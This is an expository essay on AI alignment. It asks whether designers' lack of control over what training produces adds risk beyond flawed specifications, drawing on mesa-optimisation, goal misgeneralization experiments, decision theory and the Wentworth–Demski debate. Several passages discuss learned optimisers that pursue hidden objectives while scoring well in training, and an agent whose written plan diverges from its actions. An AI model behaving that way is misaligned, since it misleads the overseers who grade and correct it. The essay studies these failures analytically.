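# Does lacking direct control over a learning process add risk beyond the limits of specification?

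## What a specification is, what a learning rule is, and what control adds

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing them out. Designers decide what the program should be good at, collect examples or build an environment for it to practise in, and pick a general procedure that keeps adjusting the program until it scores well. The result today is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand, or can tell in much detail from looking at them what the network will do.

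AI safety researchers disagree about whether this lack of control is dangerous in itself. One view is that it adds no risk, because designers would gain nothing by writing the program themselves if they could not describe good behaviour any better than ordinary learning procedures already learn it. The opposing view is that trained programs fail in ways that a poor description of the task does not explain. Failures of specification and failures of training are easy to confuse, because a system can misbehave in the same way whether its designers asked for the wrong thing or did not get what they asked for.

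Turing (1950) already described the lack of control over a learning machine. He proposed building a program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly because he estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. The machine's teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and guessed that a very large number of different solutions would satisfy them. If he was right, the teacher can be satisfied without knowing which solution the machine has found.

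### A training run, step by step

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a toy example small enough to follow all the way through. An agent has to find doors in mazes, and all the doors in its training mazes happen to be red. The designers choose an objective, the quantity that training will raise: 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise. They choose the data, a large stock of mazes. And they choose a learning rule, say a simple form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial, error and reward. Then the run goes like this:

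1. The network starts with random weights. It takes in a picture of the maze and puts out a probability for each possible move, so at first the agent wanders.
2. Now and then the agent blunders into a door, and the training software records a 1.
3. The learning rule works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have made the moves in the successful attempts more probable. It nudges each weight that way.
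4. The software repeats this over many thousands of mazes until the agent reaches the door nearly every time. The designers stop, and the weights stay as they are.

The learned system is the network with its final weights. Step 3, the learning rule, contains no description of a door. With different rewards, the same rule would train a network to steer a boat. This generality makes it a standard learning rule, like Bayesian updating or gradient descent on a measure of error. Everything specific to this task has to come from the reward and the mazes.

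A reward signal gives the learner little information. Turing pointed out that a teacher who can communicate only through reward and punishment can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. Each attempt at a maze yields a 1 or a 0, so ten thousand attempts carry at most ten thousand bits, and in this example none of them distinguishes "door" from "red thing".

The specification is everything the designers write down or choose in order to express what they want, which here means the objective and the mazes. Usage varies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, traces misaligned behaviour to a specification that is either incorrect or leaves several goals open, while the subtitle of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". The maze designers rewarded the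 right thing on too narrow a set of mazes, so their specification was correct if the word covers only the objective, but incomplete if it also covers the data. The wider meaning is more useful, since designers choose the mazes just as they choose the reward.

### Which program comes out

In training mazes where the door is the only red object, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for anything red both earn perfect scores. In a maze with a blue door and a red barrel, the first goes to the door and the second to the barrel. Learning from examples normally leaves this kind of ambiguity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of a shopper who guesses from colour and softness whether a mango will be good. They point out that for any set of data, any number of classifiers fit it perfectly but behave differently on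 cases not yet seen. The instruction to minimise error on the examples does not determine which of these classifiers to return.

When several generalizations fit the training examples, inductive bias determines which one the system learns. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Bias can work by restriction, as when designers rule out the program "go to red things" by giving a network only greyscale pictures. It can also work by preference, when the network could learn either of two programs but training tends to produce one of them.

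A real experiment on a preference between colour and shape comes very close to the toy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem, and so colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line lay across its path to the gem. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, and the designers had expressed no preference either way.

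In some learners the preference is out in the open. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a weight for each hypothesis before any data come in, and updates the weights by a fixed formula. For the two maze hypotheses it reads:

P(door | data) / P(red | data) = [P(data | door) / P(data | red)] × [P(door) / P(red)]

As long as every door is red, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the first bracket on the right equals 1. If the prior gave "door" 0.3 and "red" 0.7, the learner keeps those probabilities however many mazes it sees. A single maze in which the agent earns its reward at a blue door reduces P(data | red) to zero, and the probability of "door" becomes 1. The prior therefore decides between hypotheses that the data can't separate. If designers write the prior down, it is part of the specification, because they have said what they expect or want in the cases they did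 not show.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) lists priors over a model's weights as one way of creating a "soft" inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. The preferences of neural networks trained by gradient descent are mostly less deliberate. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish explicit biases, such as a penalty on large weights, from implicit ones that result from the network's architecture. Designers usually choose the architecture for other reasons, and the implicit bias is a side effect.

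None of this would matter if the agent only met mazes like the ones it trained on. The blue door is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Classical guarantees about learning rule out such a shift by assuming that training cases and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Evan Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the assumption basically never holds in practice, if only because the date advances and the world changes.

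Continuing to train the system while it is in use can correct a mistake only after the system has made it. Hubinger argued that each new case arrives before any training on it can happen, so the system has to act on what it has generalised from earlier cases. Later correction is good enough if a robot gets stuck behind a barrel, but not if the mistake is irreversible.

### Three places where control can be missing

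So far, the control that designers lack is over the solution. They write the learning rule but not the program it finds. They can test that program and change it indirectly, through penalties and further training.

Designers can also lack direct control over learning that happens inside the finished system. Suppose the rewarded colour in the maze task differs from one batch of mazes to the next, and the network has a memory. To score well, it has to find out which colour is rewarded in the current batch and then stick with it. After training, the weights no longer change, but the agent still improves over the course of each batch because it keeps what it has found out in its memory. The weights determine how quickly it gives up on a colour and how far it trusts one lucky reward, and no designer chose either. Hubinger and colleagues cite two early networks of this sort, one from Wang and co-authors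 and one from Duan and co-authors, who described their networks as carrying out reinforcement learning of their own. Language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

Training, rather than the designers, produced the procedure that turns recent evidence into new behaviour, and calling it something other than "learning" wouldn't give the designers any more control over it. One can fairly object that "learning" is too grand a word, because the line between reacting and learning is blurry. Any competent agent responds to what it observes, as a table tennis program does when it tracks the ball.

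Finally, a machine can discover even the outer learning rule, in which case designers write neither the solution nor the procedure that searches for it.

Turing asked a related question about how a machine's rules of operation can change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and that learning changes only more limited rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". The same holds in each of these cases. In the maze with changing colours, the frozen weights are the fixed rules and the contents of memory are the ephemeral ones. Unlike in Turing's account, though, nobody wrote the fixed rules.

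### Inner and outer alignment

Hubinger and colleagues supplied the vocabulary that most of the debate uses. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. A trained network may also run a search, for instance by comparing routes through a maze before it moves. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and its search criterion is its mesa-objective.

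Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. It fails if they want the agent to leave the building but reward it for reaching doors. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. It fails if training rewards the agent for reaching doors but the agent learns to plan how to reach red things instead.

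The two gaps differ in what designers can get their hands on. Practitioners, the paper observes, have "direct control over the base objective function", because they write it or train a model to supply it. They cannot directly specify the mesa-objective. The paper puts this in two lines, where θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

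π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The mesa-objective appears only in the lower line. Training evaluates the network's behaviour and never compares O_mesa with O_base, so any mesa-objective that produces good behaviour on the training mazes scores well.

Strictly, then, inner alignment concerns only learned systems that search. The maze agent might have no plan or represented goal, only reflexes that steer it towards red, and it would still end up at the barrel. In his 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimisers and uses "objective robustness" for the wider question of whether a system's apparent goal still fits the training objective in new situations. Many people use "inner alignment" for both. The wider sense is the relevant one for the question of control, because the harm done at the barrel does not depend on whether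 a search led the agent there.

The same post calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", has acceptable aims. That limit resembles perfect control over the learned program but assumes more, because infinite data would include blue doors, whereas control over the program would not add any mazes to the training set.

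### Added risk

Call the specification S. Full control is the imagined ability to make the running program do exactly what the designers specified in S, with no say left to the accidents of training. Let R stand for expected harm, averaged over the situations the system will meet and over the randomness of training. Then

added risk = R(no control, S) − R(full control, S)

Suppose that 90 of every 100 mazes encountered in use look like the training mazes, the other 10 have a blue door and a red barrel, and each failure to get out causes one unit of harm. A learned system that heads for red things gets stuck in those 10 mazes, so its expected harm is 0.10 per maze. A fully controlled program follows the objective as written, which rewards reaching a door of any colour, so its expected harm is 0. The added risk is the difference, 0.10 per maze.

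Now suppose the designers also forgot about cupboards, and in 5 of the 90 ordinary mazes the only red door in sight leads into one. Both programs go in, so the figures become 0.15 and 0.05, and the difference is still 0.10. Harm from asking for the wrong thing cancels out if it affects both programs equally, but it doesn't always. If the blue doors opened onto a lift shaft, and falling were worse than getting stuck, the barrel-seeking agent would be safer and the added risk would be negative.

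Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar subtraction in classical learning theory, which splits a trained classifier's error into two parts. The first is the error of the best classifier in the class the designers allowed, and a poor choice of class raises it. The second is the trained classifier's additional error, which measures how far the learning algorithm fell short of that best classifier.

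The definition is less precise when designers have only labelled examples. The maze objective is a formula that applies to any door, including the blue ones. Labelled examples, like the shopper's history of mangoes, provide no such formula, so they don't determine an answer for an unfamiliar variety unless the designers also write down a prior. Without a prior, "exactly what the designers specified" describes a range of programs, so R(full control, S) is also a range.

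The network's inductive bias belongs in S only if someone adopted it as a statement of what the system should do. The designers did choose gradient descent and the architecture, but if that were enough to put the bias in S, whatever training produced would count as what they specified, and the added risk would be zero by definition.

S must stay the same on both sides of the comparison because a better specification is easily mistaken for more control. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how much a change in specification can matter. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, using a standard reinforcement learning rule called Proximal Policy Optimization. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to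 the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels improved the result greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere. These changes to the training data changed S, while the learning rule stayed the same and nobody gained any control over the weights.

The same confusion can affect the thought experiment. Someone writing the maze program by hand will eventually have to decide what it should do about a blue door, and will probably think of cupboards too. The finished program may well be safer than the trained one, but some of that safety comes from decisions about what the program should do. The designers could have put those decisions into the reward and the training mazes without writing the program by hand.

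## The argument that lack of control adds no risk

If designers can put all their decisions into the reward and the training mazes, writing the program by hand looks like a slower way of giving the same instructions. The argument that lack of control adds no risk generalises this thought:

1. Designers with full control would install the best rule they can specify.
2. The best rule they can specify is no better than a standard learning rule.
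3. A system trained to do well ends up approximating that rule.
4. Where the system departs from the rule, it does no more harm than ordinary errors do.

So the added risk is about zero.

This numbered form is a reconstruction. Its parts appear separately, some of them in online discussions of learned learners such as the maze agent that uses its memory to find out which colour is currently rewarded. The argument suits that agent best. If its designers could write the procedure by which it learns within a batch of mazes, they could hardly do better than some form of Bayesian updating, because they don't know which colour will be rewarded. The procedure would give each colour equal weight, try one, and shift the weights after each success or failure. A network that scores well over thousands of batches must be doing something similar, or it would score worse. If it sometimes gives up on a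 colour one attempt too early, it loses a little reward, as any imperfect program would.

The first premise assumes only that designers want a good system and would use their control to get one. The third and fourth are claims about what training produces, which experiments can test. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about networks that learn to learn, sketched the idea behind the third premise, which is that whatever training finds will approximate "something like the 'optimal solution'". *Meta-learned models of cognition* cites results in which training across many tasks produces Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. The second premise concerns what designers know how to write down, and two famous families of theorems seem to support it.

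### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s. In his framework, the world is in some unknown state θ, a decision rule δ turns an observation into an action, and the action incurs a loss that depends on the state. The risk r(θ, δ) is the rule's expected loss if θ is the true state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule for a prior π minimises the average of r(θ, δ) over states, weighted by π.

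The mango shopper example illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of good mangoes and 30% of bad ones are soft, and that buying a bad mango and leaving a good one each carry a loss of 1. The shopper has four rules to choose from, leaving aside rules that involve chance.

| Rule | Risk if the mango is good | Risk if it is bad | Best if the prior probability of "good" is |
|---|---|---|---|
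| Always buy | 0 | 1 | above 0.78 |
| Buy if soft | 0.2 | 0.3 | between 0.27 and 0.78 |
| Never buy | 1 | 0 | below 0.27 |
| Buy if hard | 0.8 | 0.7 | no value |

Nobody should use "buy if hard", because "buy if soft" dominates it. The other three rules are admissible, and each is the Bayes rule for some range of priors.

Wald's complete class theorem generalises this pattern. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) sets out its versions and their conditions. If there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives some weight to each state is admissible. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs stronger assumptions. One of Wald's versions requires that the set of states is closed and bounded, that the probabilities and losses vary continuously with the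 state, that the set of actions satisfies a similar compactness condition, and that each prior has a single best rule. Then for any rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a version under related conditions in which every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules.

Even in the simple problem of estimating the mean of a bell curve from a sample, where the mean could be any number, the sample average is admissible but is not the Bayes rule for any prior. It is the limit of Bayes rules as the prior gets wider. But a limit of Bayes rules can also be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for the sample average when a statistician estimates several such means together.

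Wald's theorem supports premise 2. Under its conditions, for any rule a designer writes by hand, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state, and Bayesian updating is a standard learning rule. But the theorem compares rules by a loss function already chosen, so it doesn't help a designer who has chosen the wrong one. It also ignores how much computation the better rule requires, which may be far more than any real machine can do.

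More importantly, Wald's theorem doesn't specify a prior. It rules out one of the shopper's four rules but doesn't rank the other three, which are all Bayesian. If 80% of the mangoes on the stall are bad, "always buy" has an expected loss of 0.8, "buy if soft" 0.28 and "never buy" 0.2. A designer who knows something about the stall can therefore specify a much better Bayesian rule than one who starts from a standard prior.

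A carelessly chosen prior may not guarantee even admissibility. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), a complete class theorem lets one restrict attention to Bayes rules, but a particular Bayes rule may still be inadmissible. This can happen if the prior gives some state zero probability. For example, if a maze designer's prior rules out blue doors, every way of behaving at a blue door counts as equally good, including walking off to the barrel.

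The open prior also causes a problem between premises 2 and 3, because the argument needs the trained system to approximate the same rule that the designers would have installed. In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one commenter claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, eventually does about as well as possible on average over "some natural prior". The commenter added that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for deep reinforcement learning. If so, the trained system may be Bayesian for one prior and the designers' rule Bayesian for another, as with "always buy" and "buy if soft", so showing that a system is approximately Bayesian doesn't show that it is close to what its designers would have written.

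### No free lunch

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning in the 1990s. Wolpert summed up their lesson as "all learning algorithms are equivalent". If that were right, premise 2 would be trivially true, since no rule designers wrote could beat a standard one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with an example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule must give a guess for each of the seven possible records of past days (nothing yet, tasty, not tasty, and the four two-day records), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three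 mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, so predicting the same as yesterday does no better than predicting the opposite.

A defender of premise 2 should be wary of relying on the theorem, because it implies that a standard learning rule does no better than a nonsensical one, as well as that designers can't improve on the standard rule. The result also depends on averaging over all histories as if they were equally probable, which would mean that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier analysis by Rao and co-authors, who called such a world "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the assumption, and that his critics shouldn't have accepted the burden of disproving it.

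They keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the assumption. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. Every such rule must therefore have an inductive bias, which determines where it succeeds. They also report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones. In several versions of that problem, for every learning rule there is another that does well wherever the first does and in further situations too, so no rule is best. Read literally, premise 2 is false in those versions, although a designer can't tell from this which of the possible improvements would matter in practice.

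According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, many standard learning rules take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses or a prior over them. Learning theory can show that such a rule does as well as possible relative to the model it is given, but it can't justify the model itself. So the no-free-lunch theorems, like the complete class theorem, leave the prior for designers to choose.

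But designers may not be able to choose a prior well. Practitioners commonly pick between methods by cross-validation, which tests each method on data held back from its training. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) observes that the preference for cross-validation must correspond to some prior over the problems that the world presents, and that this prior is "quite difficult to express mathematically". This is the best support for premise 2. If a familiar method works because of assumptions that nobody can write down, designers who replaced it with an explicit prior might well do worse. But designers who kept the method couldn't inspect those assumptions to check whether they favour doors over red things.

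### Training on the human objective

One way to test premise 2 is to tell the learner more about what people want and see whether it helps. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Misaligned by Design* for errors that differ in how much harm they do. For example, missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. Engineers often build such a difference into the training loss, assuming that a network trained on the human objective will serve it best. Autor and colleagues call this assumption the aligned learning premise.

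They tested it on chest X-rays with deep neural networks and on the CIFAR collections of small photographs with vision transformers, a newer type of network. In the main comparisons they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version of each network on the weighted loss and another on the unweighted loss, then converted the second version's probabilities with a formula that accounted for the weights. They repeated each procedure five times and judged both versions by their weighted loss (lower is better) on test images.

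| Class with extra weight | Trained with weights | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

These are averages over the five runs. For pneumonia, the worst run with weights applied after training (0.755) beat the best run trained with them (0.796). The gains in actual decisions were smaller. The score for weighted correct classification rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change on average for infiltration.

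The explanation lies in the formula. With two classes and weights of 99 to 1, a network that considers pneumonia to have probability q should report

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

If q is 0.1, p is about 0.92, and if q is 0.5, p is 0.99. The difference between a slight suspicion and an even chance matters a good deal to a doctor, but it almost disappears from the output. Over most of the range, estimating the true probability more accurately hardly reduces the weighted loss, so training does little to improve the estimate. In economic terms, Autor and colleagues say the weights give the right incentive for choosing a classification but weaken the incentive to learn.

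The best system combined a standard loss for learning the facts with an explicit statement of what mattered, the 99-to-1 weights. The weights came from people, and the designers applied them with a formula they wrote. When Autor and colleagues left the unweighted predictions uncorrected, those predictions did significantly worse on the weighted objective than the networks trained with weights. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 2, that designers may do best to leave the learning of facts to a standard rule.

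The experiment fits premise 3 less well. The networks trained on the weighted loss scored worse on that loss than other networks the same designers could produce. Designers with full control who wanted a low weighted loss would have installed one of the others. For pneumonia, the gap was at least 0.056 in weighted loss, which is a small positive added risk if loss stands in for harm. The designers could remove this gap by changing the training objective, without any control over the network's weights.

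### Written principles and feedback on reasoning

A 99-to-1 ratio is a very short description of what people want. Designers of language models can write much longer ones, such as a set of principles about honesty and caution. A standard learning rule, by definition, contains no description of good behaviour, so a set of principles looks like a clear counterexample to premise 2.

The defender can reasonably reply that a programmer can't directly install a broad principle like "do not deceive the user". Somebody would have to define deception precisely enough for a machine to detect it, and since nobody knows how to do that, the program would have to learn the concept from examples by a standard learning rule. The principle would then be only as good as the program's learned interpretation of it. This reply doesn't work for narrow principles like "never transfer money without a person's approval",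 which a programmer can write as an ordinary check on the payment system.

Designers can also use principles in training, either by putting them into the training data or by having a person or another model grade the system's answers against them. The principles are then part of the specification, so control is useful only if training fails to teach the system some of what the designers wrote.

That could happen through feedback on reasoning. Suppose the maze agent writes out a plan before it moves, and a grader checks both the plan and whether the agent reached a door. Even when all doors are red, the grader can reject a plan to find "the red thing". If that rejection has probability 0.9 under "door" and 0.1 under "red", one rejection raises the earlier Bayesian learner's probability of "door" from 0.3 to about 0.79, before the agent has encountered any blue door. Grading the plan as well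 as the outcome is a better specification, and it contradicts premise 2 if the standard learning rule receives only outcomes.

Under full control, the agent would then act on the approved plan. Without it, the network might choose moves that don't follow the plan it writes. Training could teach the agent to write "door" while still walking towards red, because both habits get the top score in the training mazes. The better specification would then increase the added risk, because only the controlled program would benefit from the feedback.

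Graders can also be wrong about what good behaviour looks like. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a truly aligned AI probably wouldn't tell its graders everything they most wanted to hear, so graders may mark it down even on familiar tasks and "systematically" select for the wrong thing. This is a fault in the specification, because a designer with full control who defined good behaviour by the same graders' judgements would build in the same mistake.

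Premise 2 is therefore plausible for tasks where designers know nothing useful that the learner couldn't find out for itself, as with the rewarded colour, but it fails where designers know something about the situations the learner will face, or about what they themselves value, and can express it in a form a program could follow.

### The sum with invented numbers

Suppose that a specification is silent in 10% of the cases that a system meets, because its designers never thought of them. A fully controlled program still has to do something there, so it applies the instructions as written, as the maze program did with cupboards. Say this causes harm in 30% of the silent cases, that following the specification is harmless everywhere else, and that every harm counts the same. Full control then gives

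0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

An uncontrolled system with the same specification does equally badly in the silent cases. It also departs from the specification in 1% of the other cases, and half of those departures are harmful:

0.03 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0345

The added risk is 0.0045 per case, which raises the expected harm by 15%. More than four-fifths of the harm still comes from gaps in the specification. Whether the added risk is "about zero" depends on what the system is for.

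Now suppose that the system picked up habits in training that help where the instructions run out. It might have learned from human examples to stop and ask when something looks odd, though nobody listed that as a requirement. If those habits reduce harm in the silent cases from 30% to 20%, the total is

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.0045 = 0.0245

and the added risk is −0.0055. The break-even point is 25.5%: any habit that brings harm in the silent cases below that makes the uncontrolled system the safer of the two.

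The added risk can therefore be positive or negative. The four premises only limit how much worse an uncontrolled system can be, so concluding that the added risk is "about zero" also requires assuming that the system isn't much better. The sum is just as sensitive to the assumption that all harms are the same size. If the average harmful departure did ten times the damage of an ordinary error, the departures would contribute 0.045 instead of 0.0045, and the helpful habits would no longer offset them.

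People who reject the argument deny different premises. Someone who expects developers to install whatever sells best, even with full control, denies premise 1. Someone who thinks people already know a good deal about right conduct that a learning rule lacks, and could write it into a program, denies premise 2. Hubinger and colleagues deny premise 3 as a general claim, because a learned optimiser can do well in training while pursuing an objective of its own. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* objects to the same premise more cautiously, on the grounds that nobody has an argument that rules out misaligned learned optimisers, even in cases where one might naively expect such an argument. Others deny premise 4 because they fear that, although trained systems nearly always come close to the intended rule, the remaining errors will fall where they do the most damage. People who attribute every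 bad result of a perfect search to the objective, data or prior can accept most of the argument, but have to make an exception for searches that go wrong.

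## Whether every failure of a learned system is a failure of specification

In a 2021 comment on Abram Demski's post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used that exception for faulty searches to define "inner alignment". He proposed reserving the term for cases where a search misses the best solution and so gives something inside the system a chance to manipulate the search. He argued that everything else that looks like an inner failure is either a mistake in what the designers asked for or an ordinary error of generalisation. If he is right, designers who got the specification right would only have to worry about the search.

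### Objective, data and prior as one unit

Wentworth starts from the claim that a training objective has no meaning on its own. When designers build a system to maximise expected value E[u(X)], X is a variable in the system's model of the world, and the world may not divide up the way the model does. The data or the prior determines what X refers to. Engineers routinely use the same objective on different datasets and get systems that do completely different things.

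His example of permuted labels makes this exact. Suppose the mango shopper keeps a record of n mangoes, with x_i for the colour and softness of each and y_i for whether it was good or bad. Training looks for the classifier f with the lowest total error,

Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let σ be the operation that swaps "good" and "bad". A careless programmer might put the swap into the objective, so that the software compares f(x_i) with σ(y_i). A careless clerk might put it into the data, by writing σ(y_i) in the record where y_i belongs. Either way the software computes

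Σ ℓ(f(x_i), σ(y_i))

for every classifier, and training returns one that recommends bad mangoes. Everybody would call the programmer's mistake a fault in the objective. Wentworth concludes that the clerk's mistake belongs under the same heading, because no line separates a bad objective from bad training data.

For Bayesian learners, he extends the point to the prior. The maze learner began with a probability of 0.3 for "door", and one rejected plan raised it to about 0.79. A designer who had written 0.79 into the prior would have got the same predictions from then on. The objective, data and prior make up the specification, and a change in one can have the same effect as a change in another.

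The equivalence is exact for scores on the training examples but less complete outside them, where the maze reward still assigns a score and a record of mangoes doesn't. Wentworth could reply that "door" in the reward code means an object in a simulator, and that the code doesn't identify the doors of a real building. The size of the added risk depends on whether the reward code settles what to do at a blue door. If it does, a fully controlled agent goes through, and the earlier figure of 0.10 per maze stands. If it doesn't, either behaviour fits "exactly what the designers specified", and the added risk could be anything from 0 to 0.10.

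### Dr Nefarious

In Wentworth's other example, somebody he calls Dr Nefarious wants to exploit the system's predictions. Suppose, to add a detail Wentworth leaves open, that Dr Nefarious plans to publish a letter next week that will frighten anyone who reads it into paying him, and that the operators ask the system what he will publish. If the system predicts accurately, it prints the letter, and he has reached the operators without sending anything. If it prints something unrelated to his plans, he has no hold over them, but the prediction is useless. Wentworth calls this influence acausal because Dr Nefarious never touches the system and affects it only through its accurate model of him. The operators could avoid this by not asking, but they may need the answer to make good decisions.

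Wentworth attributes this failure to nobody knowing what they would want the system to print, although it looks like an inner failure because a hostile agent in the system's model of the world determines the output. No one can write down a goal that blocks the manipulation and keeps the predictions useful. If someone could, they could make it the training objective.

In a variant, a hypothesis inside the learner seeks influence, and an unrelated agent in the outside world wants to manipulate the learner. The outside agent produces a particular string of bits, which the hypothesis has predicted perfectly. The hypothesis gains weight, as any successful predictor does, and later uses it to help the outside agent. Self-fulfilling prophecies are a simpler case. If savers believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe a forecast that it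 is safe, it stays open. Either forecast comes true if believed, so an objective that rewards only accuracy ranks them equally, regardless of which outcome the savers would prefer.

If the objective, data and prior correctly express what people want, then the solution that scores best on them is good. A bad result therefore means either that the objective, data or prior was wrong or that the search missed the best solution. The first claim is close to true by definition, because Wentworth regards a good best-scoring solution as the whole point of a good specification. This makes the argument hard to fault but limits what we can learn from it about an actual system. A specification can look right in every respect anyone checked and still rank a dangerous solution highest.

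### When the score itself is missing

Demski liked the distinction but disagreed with how Wentworth classified failures. On the usual definitions, inner and outer failures can happen together, and Demski thought they do in the Dr Nefarious case. Wentworth answered that people have to work out what they want in any case. Once they have, only imperfect search is left to deal with, whereas patching the inner problem would leave them with an objective that still isn't what they want. Demski thought that solving the outer problem also depended on solving the inner one. Wentworth himself counted getting the prior right as part of saying what you want, and a bad prior was just what Hubinger and others had meant by an inner problem.

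Steven Byrnes, another commenter, would have put Dr Nefarious in neither category. He said that if a hostile AI hacks a system and changes its goals, that is a failure to defend against adversaries, and that merely imagining an adversary might create a similar vulnerability.

Demski also doubted that learning has a best-scoring solution of the kind Wentworth needs. In a well-defined search, such as finding the shortest route on a map, you can score each candidate by adding up the distances. Designers of learning systems want accuracy on future cases, which they can't compute, so they instead minimise error on the training data, perhaps with a penalty for complicated solutions. Demski calls this optimisation under uncertainty, because some of the information needed to score the candidates is missing.

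In principle, a prior would fill the gap by replacing the unknown score with an expected one. But Demski points out that designers who could compute that expectation probably wouldn't search for a model, because they could calculate the best decision in each case directly. In practice, designers often don't consider what their prior is, and anyone who did write one down would probably need an ordinary training run to approximate it. Designers also use some methods that deliberately stop before reaching the best score, because those methods work well. The prior and the search then blend into inductive bias. This is a problem for Wentworth, who puts the prior under specification and the faults of the search under inner alignment.

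Some learning problems don't need a prior even in theory. Demski's example is online convex optimisation, in which a learner chooses a point x_t in each round and only then finds out the loss function f_t for that round. Theorists judge the learner by its regret,

Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)

which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. A guarantee of low regret can hold for any sequence of losses within the allowed class, so nobody has to say in advance which sequences are likely.

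By the end of the exchange, Wentworth and Demski disagreed less. They discussed splitting the problem into a pointer, which picks out what people value, and everything to do with uncertainty, including both the prior and the search. Wentworth found it very plausible that such a split exists, though he wasn't convinced that "optimisation under uncertainty" described it. Demski still questioned whether a solution to outer alignment, as people intuitively understand the term, would remove unwanted optimisers from a prior. Wentworth assumes in his argument that it would, since he treats the prior as part of what outer alignment has to get right.

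### Generalisation as a separate problem

Wentworth also rejected a view he attributed to Hubinger, that errors caused by distribution shift are separate from specification problems. Hubinger's definitions do separate the two, because his test for outer alignment assumes infinite data and so excludes any failure that unlimited data would have removed. The maze agent that walks to the barrel is therefore a failure of generalisation for Hubinger, but a failure of specification for Wentworth, who would blame the narrow choice of mazes.

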